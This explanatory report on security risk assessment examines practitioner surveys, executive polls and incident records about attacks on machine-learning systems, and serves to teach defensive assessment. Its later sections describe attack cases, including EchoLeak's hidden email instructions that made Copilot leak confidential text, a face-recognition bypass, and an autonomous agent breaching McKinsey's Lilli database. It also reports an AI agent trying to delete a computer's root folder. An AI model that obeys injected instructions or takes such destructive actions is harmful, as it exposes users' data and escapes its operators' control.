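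Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, measured awareness among 83 practitioners in the second half of 2020. They asked about four attacks (model inversion, poisoning, evasion and impersonation, in which an attacker gets a model to identify them as somebody else). They explained each attack so that respondents could recognise it without knowing its name, but 24% had never heard of any of them. The researchers combined the answers on attacks and defences into a score from 0 for the least aware respondent to 1 for the most aware, and the median was 0.39. Because the scale is relative, the median shows how far the typical respondent trailed the most aware one, but not how much the most aware one knew.

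In the same survey, 65% called securing their models important or very important. This opinion barely correlated with their awareness score (0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match). The questionnaire's introduction said it was about security, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Academic degrees, company size and working with personal data made no measurable difference to awareness scores. Scores rose with years of machine learning experience (a correlation of 0.36), and people who built their own models or tools scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. An assessor should not take a colleague's statement that "security matters to us" as evidence that the colleague knows what the threats are.

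In the survey of 139, Grosse and colleagues compared the 40 respondents who reported knowing about attacks on machine learning with the 99 who did not. The knowledgeable group rated every real attack as more relevant than the others did, but did not rate the made-up one higher. This is good evidence that knowledge improves judgement and doesn't simply increase alarm. The knowledgeable group was also no more likely to have seen a circumvention or to expect one. General knowledge of machine learning raised concern only about evasion and membership inference, and having a technical job made no difference.

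*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, had a similar result. It surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference and a university's alumni network. Education and work experience in security were associated with concern about these attacks, while a background in machine learning was not. The study is too small to support that contrast. One of the security results was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.035) and one of the machine-learning results was not (p = 0.056), but a single different answer could have put both on the same side of the threshold.

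None of this proves that teaching people about attacks will make them more concerned. Grosse and colleagues point out that people may also read up on attacks because they are already worried. All the respondents also rated their own knowledge, and the interviews suggest that some people who feel well informed misunderstand the attacks.

### Which grounds for dismissal hold up

Practitioners are often right to dismiss an attack, since most attacks do not apply to most systems, but their reasons for doing so vary a good deal in quality.

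Lack of outside access is the best reason to rate an attack low. An attacker who cannot alter the training data cannot poison it, however strong the motive. One respondent to the survey of 139 trained only on the organisation's own clinical studies, and so had good reason to rate poisoning low. Claims that outsiders have no access need checking, though, because several of Mink and colleagues' participants regarded their data as internal and safe without knowing whether anyone had taken steps to protect it.

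Organisations can also reasonably dismiss membership inference if their data is not sensitive, for example because the training data is already public. This is not a reason to dismiss the other attacks.

Some reasons for dismissing model stealing were sounder than others. It makes sense that a model is hard to copy if outsiders cannot query it, and that a copy loses commercial value if the owner replaces the model every few weeks. However, a slightly outdated copy may still be good enough for preparing evasion attacks. Another respondent thought theft unlikely because only someone with expertise in the field could interpret the model's results, but a competitor would have that expertise. Someone else noted that the model would run on customers' own devices, so an attacker would have it anyway. That may be a reason not to worry about theft, but access to the model's internals also makes evasion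 easier.

A common but weaker reason for ranking an attack low is doubt about the attacker. Seven of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability. One of them, who worked on medical applications, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model, but a clinic that is paid by diagnosis might gain a lot. The clearest cases in the survey of 139 involved motives that few assessors would have written down in advance, such as data labellers trying to protect their jobs. Another of the 15, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen ordinary criminals commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI, probably without knowing the research term for it.

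Motive still belongs in an assessment, but failing to think of one is a much weaker reason to rank an attack low than finding that everyone who could profit from it has a cheaper way to do so.

Some practitioners dismissed an attack because it had not happened to them. One of the 15, whose company let the public upload images, was not concerned about poisoning because the company had not seen much abuse so far. This would be reasonable if the company had been looking for attacks. None of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants monitored their models for attacks, and only one had deliberately tested a model against them. Some compared current data with last month's, or waited for clients to complain. Those methods might catch a poisoned model that starts to perform badly, but would probably miss a few well-chosen adversarial inputs. Tests of ordinary accuracy don't help either, because they use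 inputs that nobody has tampered with.

Some practitioners also rank attacks on weak grounds because they mistake them for accidents. In the survey of 139, six people who thought that evasion mattered added that it was not a security issue, and one suggested that the model might have overfitted its training data. The distinction matters because retraining can correct an accidental error, perhaps permanently, whereas an attacker whose trick stops working will look for another. The two respondents who reported self-driving cars' errors as circumventions made the opposite mistake, since they doubted that anyone had intended the errors.

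Finally, many people relied on existing protections. Nine of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants believed they had some. Several did use techniques that make attacks harder, such as having a person check the model's output or retraining regularly, but they had usually introduced them to improve the model. An assessor can give credit for such measures after asking which attack each one would stop. Human checking of training data should catch crude poisoning, but it may miss the type Kakkad and colleagues describe, in which the added examples look legitimate and are correctly labelled. It also depends on the checkers, and in one of the reported cases the people labelling the data were the saboteurs. One respondent dismissed evasion because of multi-factor login and encryption, which protect against other attacks.

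### Who does something about it

All 28 organisations in the Microsoft study agreed that AI security was important to their business, but 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer did not secure their machine learning and said they lacked the right tools to do so. (The paper's introduction gives a different figure for organisations without the right tools, 25 of 28.) Five organisations had a working knowledge of these attacks, and six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

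Some practitioners expected their suppliers to deal with attacks. One organisation that rented its machine learning told Kumar and colleagues it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and platforms. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits from companies such as Google and Facebook had already withstood testing against attacks. Boenisch and colleagues found the same reliance on cloud providers, and one practitioner hoped the default security settings would be enough.

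Organisations tend not to make any one team clearly responsible for defending against these attacks. Four of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants said the responsibility lay with the client or another team. Mink and colleagues' participants variously assigned it to the security programmer, the IT department, web developers and the owner of the company. Only one of Mink's participants knew of a team dedicated to the problem. Data scientists often did not know how others had gathered their data, and the engineers who gathered it did not know what the models would do with it. Poisoning exploits this gap, because the attacker corrupts the data and the damage appears later in the model.

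Defences also take money and time. Some reduce a model's accuracy, and a participant who built financial models said that his bank would not accept this because errors lose it money. Other participants had deadlines that left no time to learn about the subject, let alone build anything. Of the 21 participants, 20 had never put a defence in place. They were freelancers who answered an online advertisement, so the proportion may not hold for large companies, though the reasons would probably be familiar there.

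Grosse and colleagues counted up to seven defences per organisation, including general measures such as documentation, plans for a safe shutdown and incident response. Organisations tended to have more defences if they had already seen a circumvention, thought an attack likely in the coming year, or were more mature in AI, meaning further along in putting models into use. The number of employees did not predict the number of defences. None of the factors they measured, including size, sector and maturity, predicted who had seen a circumvention.

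Organisations may protect themselves after something has gone wrong, or those with better procedures may be more likely to notice an attack. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The count of defences is also a rough measure, since a company could have all seven and still be open to evasion.

### Language models and agents

Few studies since 2025 have asked practitioners about attacks on newer systems, and none repeats the older rankings. The closest successor on agents is *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All built agents for users and had tried to reduce the risks. Each chose the three principles, such as privacy or accountability, that most concerned them for their product, discussed the related risks, and then ranked five that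 they had rated as relevant.

Inaccuracy came up most often, with 19 of the 35 describing how small errors add up when an agent works through many steps. Ten said that connecting agents to other tools and data opened new ways to attack those resources. But the paper's example is an agent that the company's cybersecurity team caught trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, the one that contains everything else. Nobody outside the company seems to have been involved. If that is typical, some of the ten were worried about malfunctions, and fewer than ten had an attacker in mind. Four years after the survey of 139, practitioners and researchers still find it hard to distinguish malfunctions from attacks.

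Developers prioritised risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, or compliance with client and regulatory requirements. They were reluctant to address a risk if the remedy would delay the product, make it less useful, or fall outside their own job. Mink and colleagues had found much the same with older systems. The conflict between security and usefulness is sharper with agents because the main remedies restrict the tools they can use and what they can do alone, which are what make them useful. The developers also lacked reliable ways to check whether their remedies worked.

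All 35 interviewees worked for one company, which has an AI ethics board and software for governing its AI, and the interviewer was working at IBM Research. Developers at a company without such resources may well pay less attention to risk. The counts show only which subjects came up in conversation, so we can't infer from them how developers would rank prompt injection against other attacks.

Security staff may view the risks differently from developers. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders. They asked about the language models these teams use for defence, for example to summarise threat reports or sort alerts. Participants rated the impact and likelihood of five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance over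 time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance by staff. Over-reliance ranked highest in almost all the interviews. Participants feared that a tired analyst would accept the model's output and miss a real intrusion.

The researchers deliberately left attacks off the list because they wanted to study the consequences of using language models, not methods of attacking them. Many participants brought up prompt injection and poisoning anyway, with enough concern that the researchers reported attacks as a sixth risk. Participants didn't rate attacks alongside the other five risks, so their place in the order is unknown, and the result doesn't show that security staff worry more about their colleagues than about attackers.

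Their reasoning was better than most in the older studies. One participant judged risk by access, rating it high for a language model open to the public and lower for a private one. Red-team specialists worried most about tools with powerful permissions, and one had found that a badly configured assistant let him see all employees' salaries. Another warned that attackers can still reach a model run on the company's own servers. A few years earlier, a security analyst had called such attacks futuristic. The comparison with the older studies is loose, since Thurner and colleagues accepted only people with hands-on experience of language models, and volunteers for such a study are likely to be interested in the technology.

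Almost all participants agreed that a company could easily prevent data leaks by running the language model on its own premises, so they considered the risk manageable. Yet 19 of the 25 worked in teams that used commercial cloud services. When practitioners rate a risk as low because a remedy exists, an assessor needs to check whether they have applied it.

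## What large surveys of executives and security staff show

Interviews with a few dozen practitioners can show how they reason, but not how common their views are. Consultancies, industry bodies and security companies publish much larger surveys every year. Leaders in recent surveys often rank attacks on AI systems near the top of their concerns, and in some surveys the share of companies already attacked is a quarter or more. These figures are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on the wording of the question, the answers offered and who replied.

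### What leaders rank highest

The largest recent survey is PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026). The accounting and consulting firm questioned 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026. More than a third worked for companies with revenues of at least $5 billion, so the answers lean towards big business. PwC asked which cyber threats organisations were least prepared to address. Half of the security leaders chose attacks on AI systems, followed by cloud-related threats (40%), breaches at third parties (34%) and ransomware (33%). Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list* reports that the 50% is the share of security and technology executives who put these attacks anywhere in their top five.

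A year earlier, in PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, cloud-related threats led with 33% and attacks on AI systems were not among the top four. If the survey listed them, they scored at most 26% and have since risen by at least 24 points. A change in the question may explain some of this rise, since cloud threats and third-party breaches also rose by seven points each, but probably not most of it.

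Security executives can feel unprepared for a threat without expecting it. Chief information security officers (CISOs) ranked quantum computing fourth among the threats they felt least ready for, although nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break the encryption companies rely on. An attack on an AI system might likewise rank high because it is new and few people know how to stop it, even if it rarely happens.

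PwC also asked security and risk leaders about "AI-enabled attacks". They felt least prepared for networks of hijacked computers directed by AI (53%), adversarial attacks (52%) and data poisoning (52%). These figures are too close to rank. The "AI-enabled" label is confusing, since an attacker can poison data or alter an input without using AI. Respondents who didn't know the technical meaning of "adversarial attacks" could have taken it to mean any attack by an adversary.

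The World Economic Forum produced *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) with the consultancy Accenture. It received 873 survey responses between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept 804, from 92 countries, after checking participants' qualifications. The respondents included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives. Academics and people from civil society and the public sector also took part, so the survey does not cover only companies.

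According to the question printed beside the report's chart, respondents were asked whether each of seven cyber risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year. AI vulnerabilities had increased according to 87% of respondents, and fraud and phishing according to 77%. The report claims that the 87% identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but respondents did not compare how fast the risks were growing. Almost any company that had started using AI that year could truthfully have said that its AI vulnerabilities had increased.

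A second question asked respondents to choose the one security issue related to generative AI that worried them most. Data leaks came first with 34% and attackers' growing capabilities second with 29%. A year earlier, according to the World Economic Forum, attackers' capabilities had led by 47% to 22%. That swing is too large to be due to chance, though the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. The current five-point lead is much less certain. If the 804 respondents had been a random sample, its margin of error would have been about 5.5 points. Among chief executives the figures were 30% and 28%, a difference of two or three people.

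The Forum also asked whether organisations had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. The share that did rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The 64% is made up of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once. The rise is probably real progress, but the question did not specify what the process had to include, so a company could answer yes whether it sends suppliers a two-page form or attacks every tool itself before launch.

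Security staff answered differently in an autumn 2026 survey by O'Reilly, which sells technical books and training. Markovic (2026) reported in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* that 49% of the 209 security professionals surveyed counted data leaking through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and 49% counted staff trusting unchecked AI output. Only about a quarter chose AI-generated phishing, although 55% had encountered it in the past year. Prompt injection was a main concern for 11%.

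Mike Loukides, a vice president at O'Reilly, suspects that phishing worries people less because they are used to it. Employees train for it regularly, and filters catch many of the emails. He considers the figure for prompt injection too low, and cites a study that found hidden text meant to trick AI systems in about 1% of CVs. At that rate, a recruiter with 500 applications would receive about five such attempts, though some or all of them might fail.

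### Why the rankings differ

Attacks on AI systems ranked first in one survey and much lower in the others. Each survey asked a different question, so the results do not necessarily contradict each other.

| Survey | Question | Answers allowed | Top answer | Attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Which threats are you least prepared to address? | Up to five | Attacks on AI systems, 50% | The same |
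| World Economic Forum | Which issue related to generative AI concerns you most? | One | Data leaks, 34% | "Technical security of the AI systems themselves", 13% |
| O'Reilly | Which AI risks concern you most? | Several | Data leaks and unchecked output, 49% each | Prompt injection, 11% |

Part of the gap comes from how many answers respondents could choose. A threat that most of them would rank third or fourth is picked often when they can choose five and rarely when they can choose one.

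The list of options matters as much. PwC offered attacks on AI systems as a single item, while O'Reilly asked about prompt injection, only one such attack. Splitting a threat into several options divides the responses among them. Leaks are also a broad category that nearly everyone understands, and they are a leading concern in other surveys that mention them. Data exposure was the top AI risk, at 61%, in the security company Darktrace's survey of more than 1,500 professionals, according to BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks*. The security company Proofpoint found that 78% of CISOs consider generative AI a security risk, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* (2026) gives the loss of customer data through public AI tools as a key concern.

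Security staff may take prompt injection more seriously than the 11% suggests, because people can express the same worry in different words. Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals about how their organisations secure AI. Asked which parts of an AI system worried them most, they most often named the credentials an agent acts with and the prompts, retrieved content and memory it works from. Indirect prompt injection arrives through that content. When O'Reilly's respondents were asked about agents, they worried most about excessive permissions and agents without an obvious owner. Permissions determine how much damage an injection can do.

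Answers also differed by respondents' jobs. In the Forum's survey, chief executives ranked AI vulnerabilities second among all cyber risks, after fraud and phishing. CISOs' top three were ransomware, supply chain disruption and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. The Forum suggests that chief executives are preparing for new threats while CISOs concentrate on keeping operations running. Another possible explanation is that chief executives hear more about AI and CISOs spend more time dealing with ransomware.

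Executives sometimes worry less about AI risk than their staff. A 2026 report by the security company Heimdal found that 29% of US executives said AI risk was under control, while only 7% of practitioners agreed. In the UK the figures were 18% and 11%. ITPro's *IT teams are bullish on AI tools* reports that British teams with a full view of how their organisation used AI were the most likely to call data leaks a leading concern, compared with only 27% of teams with no view of it. Assessors should therefore be suspicious of calm answers, because a low level of worry can mean that nobody has checked how the organisation uses AI.

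The Forum reports that chief executives of highly resilient organisations rank AI vulnerabilities first, while those of insufficiently resilient ones rank them fourth, and suggests that resilient organisations are more attuned to new risks. All the percentages it publishes are consistent with 27 respondents in the first group and 16 in the second. If those are the true sizes, a few different answers could reorder either list. The chief executives also rated their own organisations' resilience.

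Press reports also introduce errors. Business Chief's *How is AI Growth Making Cybersecurity a Boardroom Priority?* attributes the Forum's 34%, 29% and 13% to chief executives, but those figures cover all respondents. The chief executives' figures were 30%, 28% and 15%. The mistake is small here, but it would have been serious if the two groups had disagreed more.

An assessor can reasonably conclude from these surveys that data leaks through employees' use of AI are a widespread concern, and that many large companies feel unready for attacks on their AI. The rankings do not show how often attacks happen.

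### How many companies report an incident

Some surveys do ask about incidents, and three have produced especially high figures. In 2025 IO, a British company formerly called ISMS.online, announced that 26% of organisations surveyed in the UK and US had suffered data poisoning in the past year. In May 2026 the security company Check Point reported that 54% of respondents had experienced an "AI-related security incident". The oldest and highest figure comes from the AI security company HiddenLayer. Cawley (2024), in *Study*, reported that 77% of businesses in HiddenLayer's survey said their AI had suffered a breach in the previous year.

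| Claim | Who answered | What counted | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO, 26% | 3,001 people working in information security, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US | Choosing data poisoning from a list of incidents the business had experienced in 12 months | Software for managing compliance |
| Check Point, 54% | 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals worldwide | Shadow AI, AI-generated content used in an attack, or sensitive data leaked to or through AI services | Security software |
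| HiddenLayer, 77% | IT leaders | A "breach" of the company's AI | Protection for AI models |

Check Point found that 54% of cybersecurity and IT professionals had faced an "AI-related security incident". According to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'*, the most common category was unauthorised or shadow AI (41%), followed by AI-generated content in attacks such as phishing or deepfakes (37%) and sensitive data leaked to or through AI services (32%). Of these categories, only the leaks could include external attacks on an AI system, and employees probably caused many of them. The 54% may well be accurate, but it provides almost no information about evasion, poisoning or prompt injection.

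HiddenLayer's figure of 77% is harder to judge, because Cawley's article repeats it without explaining what counted as a breach. The article also quotes the company's chief executive, who called AI "by a wide margin, the most vulnerable technology" ever put into production. If "breach" included leaks and misuse by staff, the figure is believable. If it meant deliberate attacks on models, such attacks would have been common by early 2024, although only 3.6% of the 139 practitioners in the earlier survey had been able to describe one. Without a definition, the figure is weak evidence of how common these attacks were.

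IO's claim deserves the closest look because it names a specific attack, data poisoning. IO commissioned the market research firm Censuswide, and *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) presents the results. Respondents chose from a list of incidents, and 26% selected data poisoning, compared with 30% for phishing, 29% for malware and 19% for ransomware. It would be surprising if poisoning were almost as common as phishing, because anyone with an email address can receive a phishing message, while poisoning requires access that few outsiders have.

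Other answers in the same survey are odd too. Between 15% and 31% of respondents chose each type of incident with a reported figure, from supply chain compromise to data breaches. Such similar rates are unlikely for events that differ so much in difficulty, but would be expected if many people ticked a few items without much thought. Only 31% reported a data breach, yet 80% said that some of their data had been compromised. In addition, 71% said their organisation had been fined for a breach or a violation of data protection rules in the past 12 months. The report presents this as an improvement because the share without a fine had risen from 0% in the 2024 survey, which would mean that every organisation surveyed that year had been fined.

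This gives reason to doubt that respondents answered the incident questions carefully, though it doesn't show that the poisoning figure is wrong. The report also found that 86% felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning, which is hard to believe because even specialists struggle to detect it.

A compliance company benefits from figures that make compliance look urgent, and the other sponsors also stand to gain from worry about the problems they measure. Darktrace launched a product for monitoring AI tools and agents on the day it published its survey. PwC, which provides managed security services, calls them "essential" in its summary. Sponsors seldom need to invent anything to get a useful result, because they choose the questions and the headline findings. A finding that goes against the sponsor's interest carries more weight. O'Reilly sells training, so it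 had little to gain by reporting that prompt injection, a subject it could teach, worries only 11%.

IO's next survey, in 2026, asked managers who had experienced an incident for the main cause of their most significant incident or near-miss, and 25% blamed misuse of AI while 24% blamed phishing. Even with 3,000 randomly chosen respondents, a one-point gap could easily be chance. Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *Employee AI misuse emerges as major security risk* overstates this result when it opens by saying that employee misuse of AI now poses a greater risk than phishing.

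### Confirmed, suspected and unknown

High totals often combine confirmed and suspected incidents. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026, and 78% of their organisations reported AI-enabled attacks. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that 45% had confirmed such an attack and 33% suspected one. Matt Bromiley, who teaches at SANS, suspected that AI had written the intruders' scripts in one of his own cases, because they came in quick succession and contained unusually clear comments and instructions, but his team never found proof. Most companies have less evidence than an experienced investigator, and even the confirmed attacks may not have involved the victim's own AI.

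The Darktrace survey supports the same conclusion. According to a blog post about it published by the Cloud Security Alliance, criminals use AI as a tool more often than they attack it. A survey that counts both under one heading will therefore mostly measure criminals' use of AI as a tool.

The security company Trellix asked 600 CISOs about insider incidents, a term that covers employees and other trusted users. Most respondents now include AI agents too. In the past 12 months, 95% of companies had an insider incident with some link to an AI agent or other autonomous system. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) points out that any link counted, so the figure doesn't measure severity. On average, respondents attributed 28% of their insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems, 43% to human carelessness and 29% to deliberate abuse by people. The 28% is a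 better guide to the size of the problem than the 95%, though it includes agents that simply malfunctioned.

According to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*, the identity software company FusionAuth found that 65% of respondents had a confirmed "AI identity-related security incident", which presumably involves the accounts and credentials that AI systems use. The 26%, 54%, 65%, 77% and 95% figures can't be compared directly because no two of them count the same events.

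Many organisations do not know whether they have had an incident. In Check Point's survey, 24% could not confirm whether they had because they lacked the visibility, and at most 22% could say that they had not. ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit and security, found that a third of European organisations did not know whether an AI-powered attack had hit them. Some reports leave out these answers, which raises both the "yes" and "no" shares. In IBM's breach study, 11% of breached organisations were unsure whether they had had an incident involving shadow AI. IO's report concludes that they "probably did", though nothing in their answer supports that.

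Survey answers can also be used as evidence of incidents. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. One entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026), summarises a survey by the security company Bitdefender. A stated reason for including it is that 59.2% of respondents had experienced AI-driven social engineering attacks. An assessor who used the monitor to check a survey could therefore be comparing it with another survey.

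### How wrong answers can swamp a rare attack

Even an honest survey with a clear question can overstate how common a rare event is. When very few organisations have suffered an attack, mistaken yes answers can outnumber mistaken no answers, because nearly all respondents come from organisations that were not attacked.

Consider a hypothetical survey of 3,000 organisations, of which 2%, or 60, suffered data poisoning in the past year. If 90% of the victims know about it and say so, there would be 54 correct reports. If 25% of the other 2,940 wrongly say yes, perhaps because they confuse poisoning with bad data or a corrupted database, there would also be 735 mistaken reports. The survey would then record 789 victims, or about 26% of respondents, and only about one in 15 of them would be genuine.

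In general:

reported share = (true share × share of victims who say yes) + (share of non-victims × share of non-victims who say yes)

If the true share doubled to 4%, the same survey would show 27.6%, an increase most readers would put down to chance. The result would depend almost entirely on how often people make the mistake. The same errors matter much less for a common event. If 80% of organisations had received phishing emails, the survey would show 77%.

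The formula can also estimate the true share of victims from the reported share. If 26% of respondents report an attack and 90% of real victims say yes, the true share depends on how often non-victims mistakenly say yes, as follows.

| Non-victims who wrongly say yes | True share of victims |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.9% |
| 10% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 25% | 1.5% |

The calculation shows that a reported 26% is compatible with poisoning being anything from common to very rare. It does not prove that IO's figure is wrong, because nobody has measured how many of its respondents answered by mistake. The true share could even be higher than 26%, since victims of poisoning may not notice it, which is also why the 90% in the example is generous.

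A survey company could narrow the range with little extra work by asking people who say yes to describe what happened, as the survey of 139 practitioners did. It could also add an invented type of incident to the list and see how many people claim to have had it. If 20% did, much of a reported 26% for a real but rare attack could also be false.

A larger sample would not correct for mistakes of this kind, which don't cancel out, or for the choice of respondents. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose respondents more carefully for its *Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey Wave Five*. It drew random samples of 521 businesses and 273 charities, contacted them by telephone and online, and weighted the answers to represent such organisations in general. Its sample is much smaller than PwC's or IO's, but a random sample of 521 supports conclusions about businesses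 that 3,000 volunteers may not. People can still misunderstand a question when they are randomly selected, so even a survey like this could exaggerate how common a rare attack is.

### A checklist for reading a survey

- What was the exact question? Look for it in the sponsor's own report, since headlines often change it. Worry, unpreparedness, growth and experience are different things.
- Does the event involve someone attacking an AI system? If the total includes shadow AI, leaks by employees or AI-written phishing, look for a breakdown.
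- What else could respondents choose, and how many answers could they give?
- Who answered, and would they know? A chief executive may never hear about a poisoned model, and a security analyst may not know what data the company trains on.
- How did the researchers find these people, and how many answered this particular question?
- How does the report treat "suspected" and "don't know"?
- Are the other answers believable? Compare a rare attack with a common one such as phishing, and see whether last year's figures make sense.
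- What does the sponsor sell, and would a lower number have hurt its sales?
- If a quarter of the people who had no incident said yes by mistake, would anything be left of the result?

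## What recorded incidents show about likelihood and cost

An incident record describes how someone reached a particular system, what they did to it and what harm they caused, whereas survey answers depend on what respondents believe, remember and take the question to mean. One well-documented case proves that an attack works outside the laboratory, and it may reveal a point of entry that an assessor had missed. Records are much less useful for estimating how often attacks happen, because they contain only the events that somebody noticed, disclosed and wrote up.

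### What gets into the records

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and has editors review them. According to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, it counts any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. A self-driving car crash therefore qualifies even if nobody attacked the system. The OECD's monitor doesn't require an attacker either, and it covers hazards as well as harms.

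MITRE's ATLAS case studies are a small, selected set of attacks, some of them exercises by researchers. MITRE also has an initiative that lets organisations share AI incidents directly. It could collect cases that the press never hears about, but only from organisations that choose to take part.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999, gives an identifier to each published software flaw. An entry shows that an attack was possible, but not how many incidents followed, since one flaw can lead to many or none.

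Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws, and have since updated the counts to July 2026.

| Record | What gets in | What it misses | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms that someone submits, mostly from press reports | Attacks that no journalist covers | Over 1,500 |
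| OECD monitor | AI incidents and hazards in the news | The same | Over 16,600 |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | Selected attacks and research exercises | Nearly everything else | 31 |
| CVE list | Flaws in software that someone has published | Whether anyone used the flaw, and most systems that companies build for themselves | Counts flaws, not incidents |

(The figure of 31 is probably out of date, since MITRE's own count was already higher in 2025.)

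Few people decide what goes into the AI Incident Database. In May 2024, four named individuals had submitted almost half of its 657 incidents, and its eight most frequent sources were all British or American news outlets. News outlets are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults a customer than a manufacturer in Poland that discovers someone has been copying its model, and the manufacturer would probably prefer no coverage.

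Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, matched 320 incidents in this database to 47 companies that sell AI. Most of the incidents concerned content that models produced, whereas researchers and the companies' own security policies tended to deal with technical flaws. A low count of data poisoning cases in the database reflects what newspapers report as well as how often poisoning happens.

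### Why a count is not a rate

The AI Incident Database more than doubled in size between May 2024 and July 2026. Companies deployed far more AI in that time and journalists paid it more attention, so the number of incidents per system might have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

To turn a count into a yearly rate, an assessor needs two more numbers:

yearly rate = incidents recorded in the year ÷ (share of incidents that reach the record × number of exposed systems)

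Ten recorded cases of data poisoning in a year could reflect very different rates of poisoning. If outsiders could have poisoned a million systems and every case was recorded, the rate would be one in 100,000. If only 10,000 systems were exposed and one case in 50 was recorded, the rate would be one in 20. Nobody has measured how many systems are exposed or what share of cases is recorded.

Comparing the counts for two types of attack within one database is also unreliable, because some attacks are more visible than others. A user who makes a chatbot swear through prompt injection can share a screenshot, while the theft of a model leaves nothing that outsiders can see. A count of genuine cases does give a minimum number of attacks, but the details of each case are usually more useful than the total.

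### Attacks that hurt someone

The case practitioners brought up in 2020 was Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. Its attackers needed only a Twitter account. Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within a day and apologised, and the harm was to the company's reputation. Some of the worst posts came from users simply asking Tay to repeat a sentence, although people usually cite the case as an example of data poisoning. Motive is part of the lesson for an assessor, because nobody stood to make money and a crowd joined in for the fun of embarrassing a famous company.

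MITRE's case studies include a much more expensive attack, on the face-recognition check that protected a local government's tax system in China. Two people obtained photographs of other people's faces, animated them with software and used a modified phone to submit the resulting video in place of the camera's picture. They set up a shell company, issued false invoices and collected about $77 million. They needed an ordinary taxpayer's access but no knowledge of the model. The loss was large because of what the model protected, so an assessor should base loss estimates on the whole system.

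Another case came through a supplier. The add-on described earlier, which copied outgoing emails to an attacker, worked because people installed it and connected it to their agents, so its author didn't have to fool a model. Agents make such add-ons more attractive to attackers because users routinely give them access to email and files, but the remedy is the same checking that any third-party software needs.

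Many attempts at evasion never become a named incident. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the model was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, and experts had to decide. Most of these pages differed from anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. The attackers needed only to put up a web page. The visible loss was the experts' time, because the company had caught these pages. The sample would not have included any page that the model confidently passed as genuine.

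### Flaws that researchers found first

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's emails and files. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and put confidential text in a web address that the recipient's software loaded automatically. This would send the text to the attacker without the recipient clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025 and said no customers had been affected.

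The title of Reddy and Gujral's 2025 paper on EchoLeak describes it as "real-world". The product was real and millions of people could have been exposed, but there was no known victim, so EchoLeak counts as zero recorded attacks in an estimate of likelihood. It still matters to an assessor because it shows that an indirect prompt injection can work against a large company's finished product, and that combining access to an inbox and confidential files with a way to send data out is dangerous.

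Pustozerova and colleagues list three more agent flaws with CVE numbers: one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, one in GitHub Copilot and one known as Reprompt. At least three of the four are in products made by Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. This is poor evidence that Microsoft's agents are weaker than others, because researchers study widely used products and Microsoft publishes the flaws they find.

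In February 2026 a security start-up called CodeWall tested Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. DZone, a website for software developers, reports that CodeWall launched an autonomous agent with no login or inside knowledge. Two hours later the agent could read and change the platform's production database, which included 46.5 million chat messages on subjects such as strategy and mergers. These figures come from CodeWall, which builds attacking agents and so benefits from a dramatic result. The lesson is that employees' conversations with an AI system become worth stealing as they accumulate, and that a thief may be able to reach them through the database without attacking the model.

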